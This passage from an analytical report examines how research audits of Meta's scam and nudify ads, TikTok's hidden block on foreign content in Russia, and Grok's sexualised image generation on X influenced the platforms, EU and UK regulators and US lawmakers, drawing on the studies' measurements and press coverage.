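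Three months later AI Forensics found a similar failure with health products. *Meta's Failing Ad Moderation* (2025) counted over 46,000 ads for unapproved drugs and deceptive treatments, which Meta had shown more than 292 million times. The count goes back to August 2023, so it cannot show whether Meta's review improved after January 2025.

### The senator's letter

AI Forensics also takes some credit for a letter from a US senator, though the letter was not about the pornographic ads it had studied. Its annual report for 2024 states that, following the study, a senator demanded an explanation from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

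Durbin (2025), then the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Zuckerberg on 11 February about Crushmate, an app that makes fake nude images of real people without their consent. He cited a report in the technology publication 404 Media that 90 percent of the app's web traffic came from Meta's platforms. His other sources were the newsletter Faked Up and a Rolling Stone article, and he didn't mention AI Forensics. His five questions concern "nudify" apps, fake advertiser accounts and ads that redirect users to banned products.

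AI Forensics supports its claim by linking to 404 Media's *Senator Pushes Zuckerberg on "Perverse Abuse" of Nudify Ads* (2025). That article attributes the senator's letter to 404 Media's own reporting and mentions AI Forensics' experiment separately, as background. The letter came about five weeks after the study, but the credit belongs to 404 Media and to Alexios Mantzarlis of Faked Up, who first tracked the traffic.

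Meta took more action after their work than after AI Forensics' study. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the app and announced new technology to detect ads for such apps, Quartz reported. The ads continued, and Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) counts at least 11,336 since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them, but often too late, since the ads had already reached millions of users. In August 2026, after another group found ads containing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, Meta said it had recently introduced better technology for blocking ads at upload, according to Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM*.

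### The Commission's case since 2024

The Commission issued the first preliminary findings in its case in October 2025. Manila Bulletin's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* (2025) reports that the Commission faulted Meta for making it hard for researchers to get data and for users to report illegal content. The findings did not cover advertising.

The Commission turned to advertising on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) provisionally concludes that Meta neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor took effective measures against them. The Commission found millions of such ads, with billions of impressions in the EU. It also found that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that scammers set up to post ads in bulk,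 and that the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments.

OECD's *EU Investigates Meta Over AI-Driven Fraudulent Ads*, a machine-written entry from August 2026, describes a new official investigation into such ads. The Commission's announcement places the December findings in the 2024 case and mentions no other case, so the entry may wrongly describe a step in that case as a new investigation.

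These findings relate most closely to the less noticed half of *No Embargo In Sight*, in which Bouchaud and colleagues described a network of financial scam ads with a combined reach of at least 128 million accounts in ten EU countries over two months. Meta had moderated less than 0.1 percent of the network's cryptocurrency ads. Neither set of preliminary findings covers Doppelgänger or undeclared political ads.

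The Commission again does not name AI Forensics. It lists public evidence from third parties, Meta's answers, internal material and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. Consumer groups have a more recent claim to credit. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites evidence from 13 member groups and complaints they filed in May 2026. Those complaints may have sped up the case, but they came two years after it opened.

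Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said that in the past year it had taken down 159 million scam ads and removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). These figures don't include the share of scam ads that Meta catches or how many people see them before they are removed. The Commission has not yet issued a final decision or a fine. The maximum legal fine could exceed $12 billion, based on Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion.

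## TikTok's replies on Russia and recommendations, and X's on Grok images

Tracking Exposed published three reports on TikTok in Russia in 2022, before the DSA applied to any platform. No EU regulator could demand answers from TikTok, which replied mainly through journalists. In January 2026 AI Forensics studied sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot on X, and the Commission opened formal proceedings three weeks later.

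### The three reports on Russia

On 4 March 2022, eight days after invading Ukraine, Russia introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "fake news" about its army. Two days later TikTok suspended livestreams and new uploads in Russia.

Romano, Faddoul and colleagues found in *TikTok content restriction in Russia* (2022) that TikTok also blocked foreign videos in Russia without announcing it. They opened TikTok in automated browsers with Russian internet addresses. From 8 March, the foreign accounts they tried showed no videos, including those of the BBC, the World Health Organization and TikTok itself. TikTok's servers still returned a short description of each account, which meant that TikTok, rather than Russian network operators, was withholding the videos.

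The block is well documented, but the researchers did not measure how much content it removed. They estimated that Russians had lost 95 percent of the content previously available to them, because Russians made up about 5 percent of TikTok's users and the researchers assumed that everyone else had posted the other 95 percent of videos. Even if that is right, most of the lost videos were in languages that few Russians speak, so the share that disappeared from what Russians actually watched was probably much smaller.

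The second report, Tracking Exposed's *Pro-war content dominates on TikTok in Russia* (April 2022), examined the upload ban by counting videos posted from Russia under a sample of pro-war and anti-war hashtags between 20 February and 5 April. The pro-war share rose from 58 percent before the ban to 93.5 percent after it. The ban should have stopped all new videos, but some accounts had found a loophole, and for a short time around 23 to 25 March anyone could upload through TikTok's website. The ban started to work only on 25 March, leaving Russians with an archive of old videos dominated by pro-war content.

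Tracking Exposed blamed the faulty ban for this imbalance. The new law explains the missing anti-war videos at least as well, since it came in the same week and only critics of the war risked prison under it. A working ban would have blocked the pro-war videos without restoring the anti-war ones.

In August 2022, Tracking Exposed's *Shadow-promotion* reported that TikTok was recommending videos it had supposedly banned. Researchers used a Russian test account to visit the profile of Sputnik, a state news outlet, and saw no recent videos. After they followed Sputnik, a video from 17 May appeared in the test account's For You feed of recommended videos. They saw the same with foreign accounts and non-political ones.

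"Shadow-promotion" is a strong term for this, because the videos appeared only after the user had chosen to follow the account. TikTok may have filtered profile pages and forgotten to filter the feed. But the test showed that videos were still getting past the ban four months after TikTok had seemingly fixed it. Romano also told Euronews that six or seven verified state-controlled accounts, and probably more, escaped the ban entirely.

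### TikTok's replies

TikTok confirmed the block on foreign videos to The Washington Post, which covered the second report on 13 April. The company said it was protecting its users and employees from the "fake news" law. Its spokesperson, Jamie Favazza, said TikTok had not "made any changes to our service in Russia since March 6". When the reporter asked why uploads had stopped only in late March, Favazza replied that "we continue working to enforce those changes".

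The two statements are compatible if TikTok decided on the ban on 6 March and took almost three weeks to make it work, but in that case the company had announced a ban it could not yet enforce. Two days after the article, the newspaper's editorial board cited the research in a piece headlined "TikTok is failing Russian citizens".

In a blog post of 20 April 2022, *TikTok content restrictions in Russia*, Tracking Exposed attributed changes TikTok made in the month after the first report to "scrutiny TikTok received from us and others". It linked to a TikTok policy post as evidence, but Romano and colleagues had already cited that post in the first report as the source for the upload ban, so TikTok must have published it before that report. TikTok may have added to it later, since the blog post refers to removals that TikTok mentions there. The videos Tracking Exposed had studied were still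 online on 20 April.

The reports are more likely to have influenced TikTok's decision to close the loophole. The first report described the loophole on 15 March, and TikTok closed it ten days later. However, Vice had reported on 11 March that Russian influencers were taking money to post propaganda, and TikTok had its own reasons to make its ban work. TikTok has not credited anyone with the fix. It also began labelling Russian state media on 11 March, too early for the reports to have influenced that decision.

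Agosti later claimed that each of the three reports forced TikTok to change or clarify its policy, but this is only partly right. The first two led TikTok to admit that it was blocking foreign content, which it confirmed in writing in its enforcement report of 30 June. Tracking Exposed notes that the enforcement report did not address the other inconsistencies. Euronews asked TikTok for a statement on the third report, but its article does not include one.

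### Hearings and letters

In a U.S. Senate letter (2022) dated 17 June, six Republicans asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether he would remove Russian state media and what the company had done about the pro-war videos uploaded in March. They named Tracking Exposed and cited its April report for the 93 percent figure, whereas Durbin's letter to Meta three years later did not mention AI Forensics. TikTok told Reuters it looked forward to answering the senators' questions, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.S. senators press TikTok on whether it allows Russian pro-war propaganda* (2022).

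In France, a Senate inquiry into TikTok called Faddoul as its first witness on 13 March 2023. According to the transcripts in Sénat's *La tactique TikTok* (2023), he said that TikTok was after money rather than political power, that its algorithm differed little from its competitors', and that any new rules should apply to all platforms. He attributed the block in Russia to the Russian law and said he knew of no secret deal with the Kremlin.

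Faddoul also told the senators about a study of the 2022 French presidential election. By a low estimate, users had watched political videos on TikTok a billion times during the campaign, and the far-right candidate Éric Zemmour was over-represented in TikTok's recommendations. A senator asked whether the far right was good at using social media or the platform promoted divisive content, and Faddoul said it was both. He added that the press was giving Zemmour unusual attention at the time, and that people were adding his name to unrelated videos to profit from his fame.

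The inquiry questioned two TikTok executives that June. The auditors clearly influenced what parliamentarians knew and asked. That is easier than getting TikTok to change its product, and neither the letter nor Faddoul's hearing shows that TikTok changed its recommendations.

### The analysis of Grok's images

xAI, which is under the same ownership as X, makes Grok. Anyone on X can ask Grok for an image by writing "@Grok" under a post, and the image then appears publicly. In December 2025 more and more users asked it to undress people in photographs.

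For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by content. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to classify them. About 53 percent showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares.

Gemini also judged that 2 percent of the images, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Many of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent of the sample. The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* reports that Grok's output reached nearly 600,000 images a day after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. At the rate Bouchaud found, about 900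 of those would have been images of this kind.

The analysis provides weaker evidence about consent. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95 percent were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. But those posts included every kind of request, and only about a quarter clearly asked for an image. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics' follow-up two weeks later, wrongly describes all 50,000 as requests for images. The individual examples are stronger evidence. Teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and strangers then told Grok to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, which it did each time.

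### X's restrictions and the re-test

X and the authorities acted within days of each other, as the follow-up's timeline shows:

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation after complaints by two members of parliament |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its analysis |
| 8 | The Commission extends an order to X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
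| 12 | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 13–14 | AI Forensics measures Grok's images again |
| 15 | X announces measures to stop Grok making intimate images of people |

In the second measurement, fewer than 10 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. AI Forensics concluded that X had added some safeguards. X probably switched on its new filter before announcing it on 15 January, because the drop came before the announcement. The limit to paying subscribers could explain part of the drop, since their share of the images rose from 22 percent to virtually all, but it is hard to see why they would be so much less interested in undressing others.

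The number of images showing people in minimal attire may have fallen even more than their share. If paying users kept making as many images as before, Grok's total output fell by 78 percent. It would now post 22 images for every 100 it used to post, and about 2 of them would show people in minimal attire, down from 53. This is a rough estimate, since some users may have subscribed to keep using the tool.

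X's measures of 15 January applied to paying users too. According to Politis' *'X' Rated*, X also said that it had removed sexualised images of children and banned the users who had made them. The New York Times found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app. On 7 January WIRED and AI Forensics had reported that people were using these to make far more explicit images and videos, with full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics reviewed two thousand of these users' conversations with Grok, and most of the content showed nudity or sex. It sent material that appeared to show minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports illegal content. On 20 January Grok could still make sexualised images of people.

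### How much AI Forensics contributed

X restricted Grok four days after AI Forensics published, but by then it was under pressure from many sides. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) had covered the images on 2 January. It also pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write its widely quoted "apology", and that xAI itself had said nothing. The French investigation began the same day, before AI Forensics published its report.

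The researcher Genevieve Oh also counted the images, and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" ones an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably showed minors, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day and the Center's to about 250,000, so the estimates broadly agree. The Center's count runs up to 9 January, so it came too late to cause that day's restriction, but it may have influenced what regulators did next.

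In Britain, PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) links the investigation to findings by the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse material. In the United States, X announced its broader restrictions within hours of a statement by California's attorney general, according to The Record's *EU launches formal investigation into X and Grok over sexual images*.

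The Commission had asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, with questions about antisemitic posts the chatbot had written that summer, IT-Online reports. On 26 January 2026 it opened formal proceedings over whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal images and gender-based violence. It also widened its 2023 case on X's recommendation systems. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says X may have had to send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok's functions. The announcement names no outside research.

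AI Forensics gave evidence to regulators. Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that it was working on the Grok images with authorities in Australia, Britain and California as well as in Europe. When AI Forensics supplies evidence, it learns only that the authorities have received it.

X would probably have restricted Grok, and the Commission would probably have opened its case, even without AI Forensics. Its early figures helped to show that the problem was widespread, and they may have made both happen sooner. Its re-test was the more unusual contribution, because it showed that X's own chatbot account had improved but that the problem remained on Grok's website and app.

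### The case in December 2026

The Commission saw no need for immediate measures in January because X kept trying to fix its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. But in June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were publicly available, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of the images disappeared after WIRED asked about them. Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence by then that the new restrictions worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

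None of these checks repeated AI Forensics' measurement. They show that Grok could still produce or host such images, but not how often it did, so it is unclear whether the share on X has stayed below 10 percent.

Ofcom's investigation is further along than the Commission's. On 14 October, Ofcom said it would next decide whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X then changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It is easier to credit Ofcom with that change than to credit AI Forensics with any of the January restrictions, because Ofcom found the fault and then described the fix. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's company SpaceX, alleging that consumers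 had been misled about Grok's safeguards, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026).

The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three yearly risk reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. In January, AI Forensics had asked the Commission to investigate the same omission.

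The scope of any decision against X depends on how far the Commission extends that reasoning. AI Forensics considers Grok's website and app to be outside the DSA, even though the most explicit images came from them. If that is right, a decision could force X to control what Grok posts on the platform without affecting the website and app. The EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December, may cover them instead.
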